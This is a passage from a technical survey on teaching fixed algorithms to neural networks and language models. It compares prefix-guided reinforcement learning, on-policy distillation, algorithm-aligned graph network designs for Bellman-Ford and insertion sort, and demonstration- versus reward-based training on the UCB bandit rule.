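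Training used eight rollouts per problem, and a group of eight provides a gradient only if it contains both successes and failures. That happens 94% of the time for a problem with a 30% success rate, but only about 5% of the time for a problem with a 0.6% success rate. The easy problems therefore determine most of the changes to the parameters that all problems share.

Another experiment used only one hard problem and one easy one. An unrelated easy problem greatly slowed progress on the hard one. A closely related easy problem had little effect, and the paper is inconsistent about whether it made learning slightly faster or slower than training on the hard problem alone. The guided version of the hard problem clearly sped up learning. The model initially solved the guided problem and both easy ones at similar rates, so the differences came from how each related to the hard problem.

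This helps reconcile the results with the two-chain theorem, which requires short instances in the training data. Every step of every instance in that task follows the same rule, so any improvement on a short chain also helps on a long one, whereas two competition problems may have almost no steps in common. Ran-Milo and colleagues also checked that their easy arithmetic problems did more than add variety. They held fixed the number of difficulty levels, the share of the hardest problems and the amount of training, and including easy problems still substantially improved accuracy on hard ones.

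### Does the agent learn the method in the prefix?

POPE needs a solution from outside the model. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead took prefixes from the model's own rare successes, in a method called PrefixRL. They selected 1,000 problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B had failed 512 times and kept sampling until they had one correct solution to each. They cut each solution at three random points, between 40% and 80% of its length, and trained the model on the problem with each of the three prefixes and on the original problem without one. As in POPE, the model did not learn to imitate the prefix.

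The strongest alternative to PrefixRL was fine-tuning on the same solutions, followed by reinforcement learning. With equal computation, including the computation used to find the solutions, PrefixRL's accuracy on the original training problems was about 45 percentage points higher, and it was about twice as efficient. For a Qwen model, the gain was about 30 points.

Setlur and colleagues proved that prefixes can make an exponential difference. For solutions of H tokens, they constructed a case in which, after T rounds of training with N rollouts each, the success rates satisfy

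$$J(\text{with prefixes})-J(\text{without})\ge 1-TN\,e^{-H}$$

as long as TN is small compared with $e^H$. With H = 30 and a billion rollouts in total, the gap is at least 0.9999. The reason is the same as in the ten-step example: with prefixes, the agent can learn the correct actions in reverse order. This is a worst case, and the result assumes that some policy the model can represent produces all the prefixes.

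Setlur and colleagues also found an effect that this theory does not explain. When they trained only on guided problems, accuracy improved first for prefixes of about the training length, then for shorter ones, and eventually for problems without a prefix. They call this back-generalisation. It took longer when all the training prefixes were very long.

Setlur and colleagues doubt that the model simply joins a learned ending to a beginning of its own. On one problem, more than half of the guided versions mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first about 90% of the model's continuations used it. During training its use declined, while an approach based on a theorem of Dirichlet, which had appeared in fewer than 2% of continuations, became more common. The same changes appeared in attempts without a prefix. They conclude that training changed internal representations shared by attempts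 with and without a prefix. The evidence comes from counting keywords on two problems, and it does not rule out that going back over earlier steps also helps.

Transfer again depended on how closely the material was related. In one experiment, the model had to solve a problem after reading a different problem and its solution. When both problems needed the same strategy, training raised pass@4 to 63% on the problem it had to solve and to 60% on the one it had only read. Ordinary training on just the problem it had to solve reached 18%. Reading the solution to an unrelated problem brought no such advantage.

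### Should training imitate the solution?

POPE and PrefixRL leave the teacher's text out of the training target. *MOER* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to imitate an expert's text as well as its own continuations. *Beacon* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) and ReGFT, the method in *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), train the model only on text it wrote itself with the help of a hint.

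| Method | What the teacher supplies | What the model imitates | When guidance ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | A short prefix of a human solution | Nothing from the teacher | It continues throughout training, alongside unguided problems |
| PrefixRL | Three prefixes of a solution the model once found | Nothing from the prefix | It continues throughout training, alongside unguided problems |
| MOER | A stronger model's solution, shortened from 100% to 10% | The prefix and the model's correct continuation | Never completely; the full solution returns after a failure |
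| Beacon | The main steps and their goals, without the answer | The model's own successful attempts, with the hint removed | When the model solves the problem in at least one of eight unaided attempts |
| ReGFT | The first 80% of a human solution | The model's own correct solution, written from the beginning | Before reinforcement learning starts |

When a continuation fails, MOER replaces it with the expert's complete solution, so everything the model imitates ends in a correct answer. Without this replacement, training collapsed, and the average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 46.2% instead of 49.1%. Reinforcement learning alone scored 45.5%, and fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning scored 48.2%. On three general reasoning benchmarks, MOER scored 59.0%, compared with 44.8% for fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning and 57.3% for reinforcement learning alone. MOER's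 advantage over fine-tuning first on these benchmarks therefore came mostly from avoiding the damage that fine-tuning had done.

Beacon trains a model to answer questions about images, if necessary by writing code. When all eight attempts at a question fail, a stronger model solves it and turns its solution into a hint. The agent makes eight more attempts with the hint, but the trainer then deletes the hint and updates the model as if it had seen only the question x. Each token's update uses the ratio

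$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,h,y_{<t})}$$

where h is the hint, $y_t$ is the token and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The denominator is the old model's probability for the token with the hint, and the numerator is the current model's probability without it. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.8 with the hint and 0.1 without. The ratio is 0.125, and when the attempt has succeeded, the gradient for that token has an eighth of its usual weight. The method therefore teaches most slowly the choices for which the model most needed the hint.

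Hints raised Beacon's average accuracy on 13 benchmarks from 57.1% to 57.6%. When training also used a reward that discourages unnecessary code, hints raised it from 57.8% to 59.0%.

ReGFT's gains were also modest. Wu and colleagues gave a model 64 attempts at each of 4,428 competition problems. It solved 68.6% of them unaided and 70.8% with part of a human solution as a hint. It solved 5.9% of the problems only with the hint and 3.6% only without it. They fine-tuned the model on correct solutions to the harder problems, produced both with and without the hint, and then used ordinary reinforcement learning. The final scores on three benchmarks were 2.9, 1.1 and 0.5 points higher than with reinforcement learning alone.

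Wu and colleagues and Qu and colleagues trained almost the same model to imitate human solutions directly, and both got poor results. In the POPE experiments, this lowered pass@1 on a standard competition benchmark from 48.1% to 33.9%. Human solutions to competition problems are short and leave out much of the reasoning, so a model that imitates them may learn to skip steps it needs.

### A teacher that scores every token

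A reward judges a whole attempt, and a prefix helps only if the agent sometimes succeeds from there. On-policy distillation avoids both limits. A student model writes its own rollout, and a teacher model calculates the probability that it would have given to each token in the same place. As *Muted Distillation* (2026) explains, the advantage of a token is

$$A_t=\log\frac{p_T}{p_S}$$

where $p_T$ is the teacher's probability for the token and $p_S$ is the student's, both given the same preceding text. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the advantage is about 0.59, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it only 0.05, the advantage is about −2.3. The student gets this feedback even if every attempt fails.

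This training penalises the student for producing tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability, but not for never producing some of the tokens the teacher might produce. This isn't a drawback for a deterministic algorithm, which has only one correct action in each state.

The method resembles DAgger in that both teach the student in states it reaches itself. DAgger's teacher gives the correct action, while a distillation teacher scores the action the student chose. An ordinary sorting program used as the teacher assigns every wrong action a probability of zero, which makes that action's advantage minus infinity. DAgger's labels are therefore simpler to use with a program, and distillation suits a neural network teacher.

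Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reports matching reinforcement learning on reasoning benchmarks with a fraction of the compute. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) is more relevant to teaching an algorithm, because its four students were trained on a synthetic skill that they almost never carried out correctly at first. After three passes through 20,000 prompts, all four were right in more than 95% of rollouts. When the answers depended on facts that the students had not learned, none exceeded about 30%. The teacher could show that a digit was wrong, but the students had no way to work out the right one.

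A student's own rollouts can also leave gaps in what it learns. According to *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), small students can learn to solve problems without learning when to stop, because the teacher stops at the end of a finished derivation and a small student rarely gets that far. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that a stronger teacher is not always better, because its scores may not separate the student's correct rollouts from its incorrect ones. The scores also add up over a rollout, so a student can improve its total by changing the length of its answers without reasoning any better.

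### From mathematics problems to a fixed algorithm

Most of these experiments use problems that each need their own idea. In examples from Setlur and colleagues, accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix reached a key step and then jumped, so a short prefix can be enough. A fixed algorithm, by contrast, applies the same few rules throughout and is often hard because it is long. In the ten-step example, a random agent given the first two steps still succeeds only once in 65,536 attempts. Backward starts or short instances suit such a task better than POPE's single short prefix.

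The poor results of imitating human solutions probably do not apply to teaching a known algorithm either. A program can record every step of an algorithm, on any number of inputs, without the gaps in a human proof. It can also cut a trace exactly between two steps, which seems to have helped R3. The bit-string task and the synthetic skill are the closest tests of learning a fixed procedure, and in both the agent went from almost no success to nearly complete success. But the bit strings were all 16 bits long, so that experiment did not test length generalisation.

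All the methods that use prefixes or hints reward any correct answer, however the agent finds it. The model that abandoned the Erdős–Gallai theorem had found a better approach, but a teacher who wants insertion sort would count a switch to another algorithm as a failure. If insertion sort has turned 5, 2, 4, 1 into 2, 5, 4, 1, an agent that continues from there can finish with bubble sort and earn the full reward.

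## How much of the algorithm is built into the learner?

When a reward accepts any correct answer, the method an agent learns depends on its learning bias, which is anything in the architecture, data format or earlier training that makes some procedures easier to learn than others. A learning bias can contain the same information as guidance. For example, a teacher who wants an agent to compare only neighbouring numbers can show this in every demonstration or build a network in which each number receives information only from its neighbours.

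### Algorithmic alignment

Several kinds of network may be able to represent the same algorithm and still differ greatly in how easily they learn it. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, explain this with the Bellman-Ford algorithm, which stores the length of the shortest route found so far from a source to every point in a graph. In each round, every point v updates its distance:

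$$d_v \leftarrow \min_u\,(d_u+w_{uv})$$

Here u ranges over v and its neighbours, and $w_{uv}$ is the length of the link between u and v (zero if u is v). Suppose a link of length 5 joins the source S to A, a link of length 2 joins S to B, and a link of length 1 joins B to A.

| | S | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | unknown | unknown |
| After round 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| After round 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

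A message-passing network already has the algorithm's loop built in. In each round, every point in the graph combines messages from its neighbours and updates its own numbers, so the network only has to learn the update inside the loop. A network that receives the whole graph as one long list of numbers has to learn the loop as well.

Xu and colleagues call this match algorithmic alignment. They divide a network into n modules and ask which function each module would have to compute for the whole network to carry out the algorithm. If $C(f_i)$ is the number of examples needed to learn the function $f_i$, the measure of alignment is

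$$M=n\cdot\max_i C(f_i)$$

A small M means good alignment. M examples are provably enough to learn the whole algorithm, with an error only a constant factor larger than that of the modules. The proof assumes that the modules train one after another on correct intermediate results, so it applies to a learner trained on the steps. In experiments where the networks were trained only on answers, better-aligned networks also needed fewer examples.

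The data format matters too. In one task, networks had to find the difference between the highest and lowest values among several treasures. An ordinary network got 9% of answers right, and one that processes each treasure separately before adding up the results got 96%. When the treasures came sorted by value, the ordinary network got every answer right, because it only had to subtract the first value from the last.

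Alignment does not determine exactly which algorithm a network learns. On a shortest-path game that takes Bellman-Ford seven rounds, message-passing networks with four rounds scored 94% and those with seven scored 95%. According to Xu and colleagues, the four-round networks match a faster version of the algorithm.

### Recovering Bellman-Ford from a few small graphs

With a stronger bias, a low training error can guarantee that a network has learned one particular algorithm. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, begin with a network that has only five adjustable parameters:

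$$h_v=\sigma\!\left(w_2\min_u \sigma(W_{1}d_u+W_{2}w_{uv}+b_1)+b_2\right)$$

The function σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and the network takes the minimum over messages, just as Bellman-Ford does. If $W_1$, $W_2$ and $w_2$ are all 1 and both b's are 0, the network computes exactly one Bellman-Ford step. Training has to find these values or others with the same effect. Nerem and colleagues prove that eight training graphs, each a path of one or two links, are enough to guarantee accuracy on a graph of any size. If every output on the eight is within ε/20 of the right distance, the error on any other graph is at most ε times the true distance, plus ε. With ε = 0.01, a distance of 100 is off by at most 1.01.

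Larger networks have many more ways to fit a few small graphs, so Nerem and colleagues add a penalty for every parameter that is not zero. Consider a network with L message-passing layers, each containing small networks with m layers of their own. It can carry out K steps of Bellman-Ford with

$$mL+mK+K$$

non-zero parameters, or ten if all three numbers are 2. Any network that is accurate on certain training graphs needs at least that many. A network that minimizes the combined loss therefore has no parameters to spare for another method, and the remaining training graphs fix the values of those it has. The training loss covers only the distances after K steps, yet the intermediate values must also match Bellman-Ford's, apart from a change of scale.

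Nerem and colleagues tested this with a two-layer network, using a penalty on the size of the parameters because gradient descent cannot minimize a count. The average relative error on a varied set of test graphs was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it. They also ran each trained network three times in a row to carry out six steps on graphs of 1,000 points. With the penalty, the error stayed at about 0.004, while without it the error rose from 0.018 after one run to 0.095 after three.

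Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, reduce the training set to K + 1 paths and use a penalty that gradient-based training can minimize, but the link lengths in the training set and the weight of the penalty grow exponentially with K. Neither result guarantees that training will reach a low enough loss, though in both sets of experiments the loss fell far enough for the network to work on much larger graphs.

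Wittig and colleagues also prove that a standard message-passing network cannot approximate shortest-path distances unless the input marks the source. On one set of 64-point graphs, the error was 0.97 without the mark and 0.0035 with it.

### How Discrete Neural Insertion Sort works

Bellman-Ford applies the same rule at every node in every round. Insertion sort is harder to build into a neural network because what happens at one position can depend on a comparison far away in the list. Mylonas and Spyropoulos designed a network for it called Discrete Neural Insertion Sort.

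The network represents the list as a chain of nodes, one for each position, with links only between neighbours. Each node holds a number and one of six labels for its role. *j* marks the position the sorting has reached, *k* marks the number being moved, and *i* marks the position to its left. At the start of each insertion, the same node is both *j* and *k*, and this combination has its own label. *Next* marks the node that will become *j*, and all other nodes are labelled as having no role. On the list 2, 4, 6, 3, 7, the network inserts the 3 as follows.

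| Step | List before | Roles before | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4, 6, 3, 7 | –, –, *i*, *j* and *k*, *next* | 6 is larger than 3 | swap |
| 2 | 2, 4, 3, 6, 7 | –, *i*, *k*, *j*, *next* | 4 is larger than 3 | swap |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 | *i*, *k*, –, *j*, *next* | 2 is not larger than 3 | insertion ends |
| 4 | 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 | –, –, –, *i*, *j* and *k* | 6 is not larger than 7 | insertion ends |

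The network does not have to learn to compare numbers. Each link carries a bit that is 1 if the sender's number is larger than the receiver's. Numbers move through a gate on each link:

$$s_v'=\sum_m g_{mv}s_m+\Big(1-\sum_m g_{mv}\Big)s_v$$

Here $s_v$ is the number at node v, and $g_{mv}$ is the gate from its neighbour m. If the gates between *i* and *k* are 1 in both directions, the two numbers swap. If all gates are 0, nothing moves. During training, a gate can take any value between 0 and 1. With gates of 0.9, a 6 and a 3 become 3.3 and 5.7, and the trainer uses the error in these values to determine which way to adjust the gates. An agent choosing discrete actions has no such intermediate values between "swap" and "stop". Outside training, the network rounds each gate to 0 or 1.

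A position's new role can depend on information from beyond its neighbours. At step 3 above, the 7 has to change from *next* to *j* because the comparison between 2 and 3 did not lead to a swap, but the 7's only neighbour is the 6. An extra node therefore collects information from every link and sends a summary to every position. After each step, the network converts its internal numbers for each position back into one of the six roles, so only the roles and the list pass to the next step.

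Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained the network on lists of 16 random numbers, giving it the correct roles and numbers as input at every step. In the tests, it used its own predictions as input instead. It sorted every test list of 16, 64 and 128 numbers and predicted every intermediate role correctly.

During training, the extra node also had to predict whether the current insertion would continue or end. When Mylonas and Spyropoulos removed only this training target, the network sorted none of the lists, even at length 16.

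### What was left to learn?

The designers supplied a large part of the algorithm.

| Part of the procedure | What the designers supplied | What the network had to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A chain in which numbers move at most one place per step | Nothing |
| Comparison | The result for every pair of neighbours | Which result matters at the current step |
| Moving numbers | A gate that can copy a neighbour's number, and the correct list after every step | When to open the gate |
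| Keeping track | The six roles, their starting positions, and the correct roles after every step | How each role changes |
| Ending an insertion | A node connected to every link, and the correct decision at every step | Which link to use, and how to pass on the result |
| Memory | A restriction to the list and the roles | Nothing |

The remaining decisions are small. A gate depends on two roles and one comparison bit, which gives at most 6 × 6 × 2 = 72 cases, and it should open in only four. These four cover both directions between *i* and *k*, with or without *j* in the same place as *k*, when the number on the left is larger.

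The perfect scores come from tests and don't prove that the network works at every length. The extra node uses softmax attention, which spreads a total weight of 1 over all the links. If the relevant link scores 8 points higher than each of the others, it gets 99% of the weight in a list of 16 and 92% in a list of 128, but only 13% in a list of 10,000. The network would need a larger difference in scores to work at that length.

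### Three ways to stop a network using irrelevant information

Mylonas and Spyropoulos based their design on an earlier one for graph algorithms, from *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024). There too, each point has one of a fixed set of states. It accepts a message from exactly one neighbour per round, however many it has, which avoids diluted attention. Quantities such as link lengths never enter the network's internal representations. The network uses them only to choose between neighbours whose states are equally important, and a separate component copies or adds them.

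After training on graphs of at most 16 points, this network solved every 1,600-point test graph for all six algorithms tested. On shortest paths, a standard network labelled 84.5% of the points correctly at that size but got no whole graph right. Without the restriction to fixed states, the new network did no better than the standard ones. With the restriction, the number of possible state changes is finite, so Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could check them all and guarantee correct execution on graphs of any size, much as Cai and colleagues had done for recursive programs. The network still had one form of help during the tests, because it ran for as many rounds as the reference algorithm.

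*ForgetNet* makes a much smaller change. In each round, a standard CLRS network receives the algorithm's predicted state and the processor's internal numbers from the previous round. Bohde, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Markov Property of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* that the state alone determines the next step, so they removed the internal numbers. Scores rose on 23 of the 30 algorithms, including insertion sort (from 70.6% to 95.2%) and depth-first search (from 30.3% to 97.1%).

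The removed connection had been useful on other algorithms. Without it, the score on Floyd-Warshall fell from 53.0% to 38.1%. Early in training the predicted states are mostly wrong, so a network that depends on them alone gets bad input for every later step. Bohde and colleagues then restored the connection with a gate and penalized the network for keeping the gate open. On Floyd-Warshall, the network used the connection at first and had almost closed the gate by the end of training. This version beat the original on all 30 algorithms and scored 98.4% on insertion sort.

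Invariance training, the idea behind Bevilacqua and colleagues' Hint-ReLIC method, keeps the memory and teaches the network to ignore items that do not affect the current step. The next table compares how many individual points the three approaches label correctly on graphs of 64 points.

| Algorithm | Standard network | Invariance training | ForgetNet | ForgetNet with gate | Fixed states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
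| Breadth-first search | 99.7% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.96% | 100% |
| Depth-first search | 47.8% | 100% | 97.1% | 74.3% | 100% |
| Dijkstra's shortest paths | 96.1% | 97.7% | 98.3% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Prim's spanning tree | 86.4% | 88.0% | 94.1% | 95.2% | 100% |

The methods that score better require more knowledge of the algorithm. A designer using ForgetNet only has to know that the recorded state is complete. For invariance training, the designer must know which additions to the input leave a given step unchanged, and these differ between algorithms. For fixed states, the designer must divide the whole procedure into a short list of roles and operations on numbers, and the design cannot express every CLRS algorithm. For example, a point that accepts only one message cannot average its neighbours' values in a single round.

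Fixed states also did not remove the need to show the network the steps. Breadth-first search was the only algorithm Rodionov and Prokhorenkova tried to teach their design from answers alone, and the design never reached a perfect score. A network with k states tended to use them to number the layers of points around the start, and it failed at distances greater than k. The correct procedure needs only two states for points and two for links, so the extra states had let the network learn a shortcut that worked only at short distances.

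### Writing the algorithm into the weights

A designer can go further and set every parameter by hand or with a program, which leaves nothing to learn. This is called neural compilation. Setting the five parameters of Nerem and colleagues' network to 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0 is a very simple example. The Tracr compiler does the same for transformers by converting programs written in a special language into weights.

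A compiled network can help show why a trained one fails. If the compiled network carries out the algorithm perfectly, then a trained network with the same architecture failed because training did not find the right weights. *Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) compares compiled and conventionally trained networks in this way on Bellman-Ford and breadth-first search. The compiled network also provides a mechanism known to be correct, so researchers can compare the trained network's internal steps with it as well as checking its answers.

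### Earlier training as a learning bias

A language model's architecture contains no chain of numbers or comparison bits, but the model has usually been trained on a great deal of code and many descriptions of textbook algorithms before anyone tries to teach it one. This earlier training also biases how it learns.

What a model has practised earlier can have a large effect. In the DELTA experiments by Sun and colleagues, a model's success on the HAS puzzles depended on which of two puzzle families it had practised first. The two families were about equally difficult, and the architecture and target task stayed the same.

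Earlier training can also set limits that rewards do not remove. In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested language models on shortest-path problems, separating the effects of training data, training method and computation at test time. The range of the training data determined what the models could do, and reinforcement learning made training more stable without extending those limits. The models handled new maps well but consistently failed on longer routes, where a network that repeats one correct step has an advantage.

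Some researchers deliberately use earlier training as a bias. Numeroso first trains networks on classical algorithms and then applies them to related problems, including optimisation problems with no known fast solution. The designer knows which algorithms the network was trained on. Nobody can list all the algorithms in a large language model's training data, so it is hard to tell how much guidance the model needed to learn a new one. A model trained on hundreds of versions of insertion sort, for example, may need only enough guidance to retrieve what it has already learned.

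### Does the architecture hide the supervision?

A sceptic could say that Discrete Neural Insertion Sort generalizes because its designers built most of the sorting procedure into it. Its perfect score and the lower score of a standard CLRS network do not measure the same ability, since the standard network has to learn to compare numbers and can exchange information between any two positions. Mylonas and Spyropoulos accept much of this. They describe the result as a trade-off in which the method requires more knowledge of the solution but executes it more reliably, and they say the method is specific to insertion sort.

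A design with so many explicit parts can be defended on the grounds that an experimenter can remove one and see what happens. Here, the network failed without the extra training target, even though that target added no new facts about the algorithm. An insertion ends exactly when the *next* role turns into *j*, so the target can be worked out from the roles the network was already learning to predict. The target gave the extra node direct feedback on its own decision, and the failure without it shows that an agent can fail to learn from a trace that contains all the information it needs.

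This does not make the target necessary for learning insertion sort in general. Mylonas and Spyropoulos report no test without the comparison bits, the chain or the fixed roles, so nobody knows which of these the network needs. ForgetNet with a gate had none of them and got 98.4% of individual items right on insertion sort, but if errors were independent, only about 36% of 64-item lists would be completely correct.

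How much built-in structure a network needs also depends on the algorithm. Nerem and colleagues' network learned Bellman-Ford from final distances alone, with a minimum operation and a penalty on its parameters as the main biases. In Bellman-Ford, every point follows the same rule, which uses only local information. Insertion sort has different roles and a decision that affects the whole list. In the one design that executed insertion sort perfectly, that decision was the part the network could not learn without separate supervision.

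## Do demonstrations and rewards teach different procedures?

Two agents can earn the same score by different methods, and their training may affect which method each learns. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Greedy Wins* by teaching language models one known rule in several ways. Some models copied worked calculations, and others learned from rewards. The researchers then compared the models' choices and written reasoning with the rule.

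### The Upper Confidence Bound rule

The task was the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. An agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, each of which gives a random reward around its own fixed average. The agent does not know these averages, so it has to divide its choices between options it knows little about (exploration) and the one with the highest average reward so far (exploitation). The usual measure of failure is regret, the best option's true average minus the chosen option's, added up over all choices.

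Upper Confidence Bound (UCB) is a standard rule for this task. It gives each option a score and chooses the highest:

$$Q+C\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}}$$

Q is the option's average payoff so far, N is the number of times the agent has chosen it, and t is the total number of choices. C is a constant that Chen and colleagues set to 0.5. The second term is an exploration bonus that is large for options the agent has rarely tried.

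Suppose that after 50 choices the agent has chosen option A twice and option B 48 times.

| Option | Times chosen | Average payoff | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| B | 48 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 1.14 |

UCB chooses B. But log t keeps growing, so A's bonus rises slowly while the agent chooses B. If B's average stays at 1.00, A's score overtakes B's after about 70 choices, and UCB tries A again. This helps the agent recover if A is the better option and its first two payoffs were unlucky.

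### Four training signals

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Before each choice, the model received the number of times it had chosen each of five options and each option's average reward. It then wrote out its reasoning and choice.

| Training signal | What the model received | What this revealed about UCB |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 32,768 worked calculations, each ending in UCB's choice | The formula and the arithmetic |
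| Matching reward | 1 if the model chose the same option as UCB, otherwise 0 | Whether UCB agreed with each choice |
| Regret-based reward | A number from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best | Nothing |
| Raw payoff | The random payoff of the chosen option | Nothing |

The matching reward resembles DAgger because the teacher responds to states the learner itself has reached. But when the learner chooses wrongly, this reward does not reveal the right choice. The regret-based reward removes luck from the payoffs. If three options have true averages of 0, 0.5 and 1, the middle one always earns 0.5, although its raw payoff on a given turn could easily be −0.5 or 1.5.

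Some models trained on payoffs that were drawn from a bell curve and could be negative, and others trained on payoffs of 0 or 1. Training runs lasted 50 choices and test runs lasted 300.

### Similar scores

The table shows results for the larger models trained on bell-curve payoffs, over 64 test runs with the same kind of payoffs. The last two columns count the runs in which the agent never chose the best option again after a given point, which Chen and colleagues call a suffix failure.

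| Agent | Average payoff | Best option chosen | Suffix failures from choice 50 | Suffix failures from choice 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Raw payoff | 1.01 | 79.8% | 1 | 3 |
| Regret-based reward | 1.01 | 81.1% | 2 | 4 |
| Demonstrations | 1.05 | 81.3% | 4 | 4 |
| Matching reward | 1.05 | 85.7% | 5 | 6 |
| UCB itself | 1.04 | 80.6% | 2 | 3 |
| Always the highest average so far | 1.01 | 71.7% | 16 | 16 |

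All four signals reduced regret to about UCB's level. The two models that learned from UCB did slightly better than UCB, but their lead of 0.01 per choice, or only three points over 300 choices, could be luck.

The model with the matching reward chose the best option most often, but among the trained models it also abandoned that option in the most runs. In each run, the trained models tended to choose the best option either almost always or very rarely. The average payoff doesn't reflect the bad runs because the good ones offset them. Five failures against UCB's two would be weak evidence alone because the counts are small, but the models' reasoning supports the same conclusion.

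The smaller model depended much more on a teacher. It chose the best option 33% of the time before training, 49% after training on raw payoffs and 57% with the regret-based reward. It reached 71% with the matching reward and 81% with demonstrations. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the long delay between trying an unfamiliar option and benefiting from what it reveals, a delay that a teacher's feedback on each choice removes.

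When the larger models were tested on a different kind of payoff, those trained with the matching reward did well most reliably. Models trained on raw payoffs or regret had more variable results in their worst runs. All the trained models could handle ten options instead of five. But they did poorly when the payoffs became much noisier and the gaps between the options' average payoffs did not widen, because that requires more exploration than they had learned to do.

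### A changed formula

The model with the matching reward had learned a different rule. In 98% of its written reasoning, the version trained on bell-curve payoffs used this formula:

$$Q+C\sqrt{\frac{\log(N+1)}{N}}$$

The total number of choices, t, has gone, and the bonus now depends only on how often the agent has chosen that particular option. For an option chosen twice, with C = 0.5, the two bonuses are:

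| Total choices | UCB's bonus | Learned bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| 300 | 0.84 | 0.37 |

In the earlier example, option A now has a score of 0.77, which won't change until the agent chooses A again. The agent will do that only if B's score falls below 0.77, so two unlucky payoffs can make it abandon the best option for good.

The model did not calculate even this formula reliably. In one published sample it set C to 1, which should have given a bonus of 0.74 for an option chosen twice, but it left out the square root and got 0.55.

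Written reasoning doesn't always match what a model does, so Chen and colleagues also checked the model's choices. The choices matched the altered formula more often than they matched UCB. When the model didn't follow the altered formula, it chose the option with the highest average more than 86% of the time, so it was even greedier than the formula. The version trained on payoffs of 0 or 1 learned a bonus of $C/\sqrt{N}$, which also leaves out the total number of choices.

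Early in training, the model wrote the UCB formula correctly but got the arithmetic wrong, for example calculating a bonus of 0.96 that should have been 1.23. Chen and colleagues suggest that training then penalised the formula for mistakes in the calculation. The matching reward depends only on the final choice, so unlike a worked calculation, it can't distinguish a wrong formula from a wrong square root.

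The reward also gave the model little reason to explore. UCB chose the option with the highest average in 83% of its first 50 choices. An agent that ignored the bonus could therefore make the same choice as UCB most of the time, and the few choices where the bonus mattered had little influence on training.

### Arithmetic errors in the copied rule

The model trained on demonstrations kept the correct formula and agreed with UCB more often than the model trained with the matching reward, but it was weak at arithmetic on unfamiliar numbers.

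Payoffs of 0 or 1 never average below zero, so the demonstrations with those payoffs contained no negative numbers. When the model trained on them was given payoffs drawn from a bell curve, it often added negative numbers incorrectly and then did not follow its own results. In one test with widely spread payoffs, 78% of its choices were not the option it had just scored highest. Lowering every option's average payoff by 1 raised this share to 89%, and raising every average by 1 reduced it to 44%.

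The matching-reward model trained on the same 0-or-1 payoffs did not break down in this way. The model trained on demonstrations with bell-curve payoffs did not either, and it agreed closely with UCB in every environment tested. The choice of training examples therefore mattered as much as the choice of method. A teacher who uses demonstrations can generate them with negative numbers, large numbers and long runs. Long runs matter because the demonstration-trained model's calculation errors jumped at the 51st choice, the first beyond the length of its training runs.

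### Calculating the rule without following it

A model can calculate correctly and still not act on the result. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, asked the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores and choose accordingly. Its calculations identified the right option 87% of the time. In those cases, it chose that option only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the highest-scoring option among those it had already tried.

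Training on raw payoffs made a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters explore more, whereas Chen and colleagues reported less exploration. The share of the ten available options that the Gemma model tried rose by 12 percentage points. The models' starting habits probably explain much of the difference. Chen and colleagues' larger model explored a lot at first, choosing the option with the highest average in only 49% of its first 50 choices, so it could gain by exploring less. Their smaller model started at 86%, and during training it first explored more and then less. The small Gemma model also tended to repeat whichever option appeared most often in its history, even if that option paid badly, and training on rewards partly corrected this.

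A little guidance about exploration helped a lot. When Schmied and colleagues added a reward of 1 for each untried option during training, the share of options tried rose from 50% to 70%. In another test, making the 27-billion-parameter model try every option once at the start nearly closed the gap to UCB without any training. UCB also starts this way, because it gives every untried option an unlimited bonus.

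Schmied and colleagues also fine-tuned the small model on UCB's choices, with and without the calculations in the demonstrations. Both versions matched UCB's regret over 50 choices on payoffs like those in training. This does not show whether the two versions used the same procedure.

*EVOLVE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared fine-tuning on UCB's behaviour with helping the model as it chooses. In the second approach, ordinary code computes Q and the bonus for each option, so the model only has to add the two numbers and pick the option with the largest total. Both worked better than giving the model a plain list of past choices and payoffs. In a film-recommendation task, where the best choice depends on the user, fine-tuning brought a small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, close to UCB's performance. The fine-tuned models also did well in new settings, which agrees with Chen and colleagues'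 finding that copying a general rule can transfer.

### Does fine-tuning memorise while reinforcement learning generalises?

These results complicate a popular claim about language models, made in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) leads them to memorize while reinforcement learning (RL) leads them to generalize. Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained a model under one set of rules and tested it under different rules stated in the prompt.

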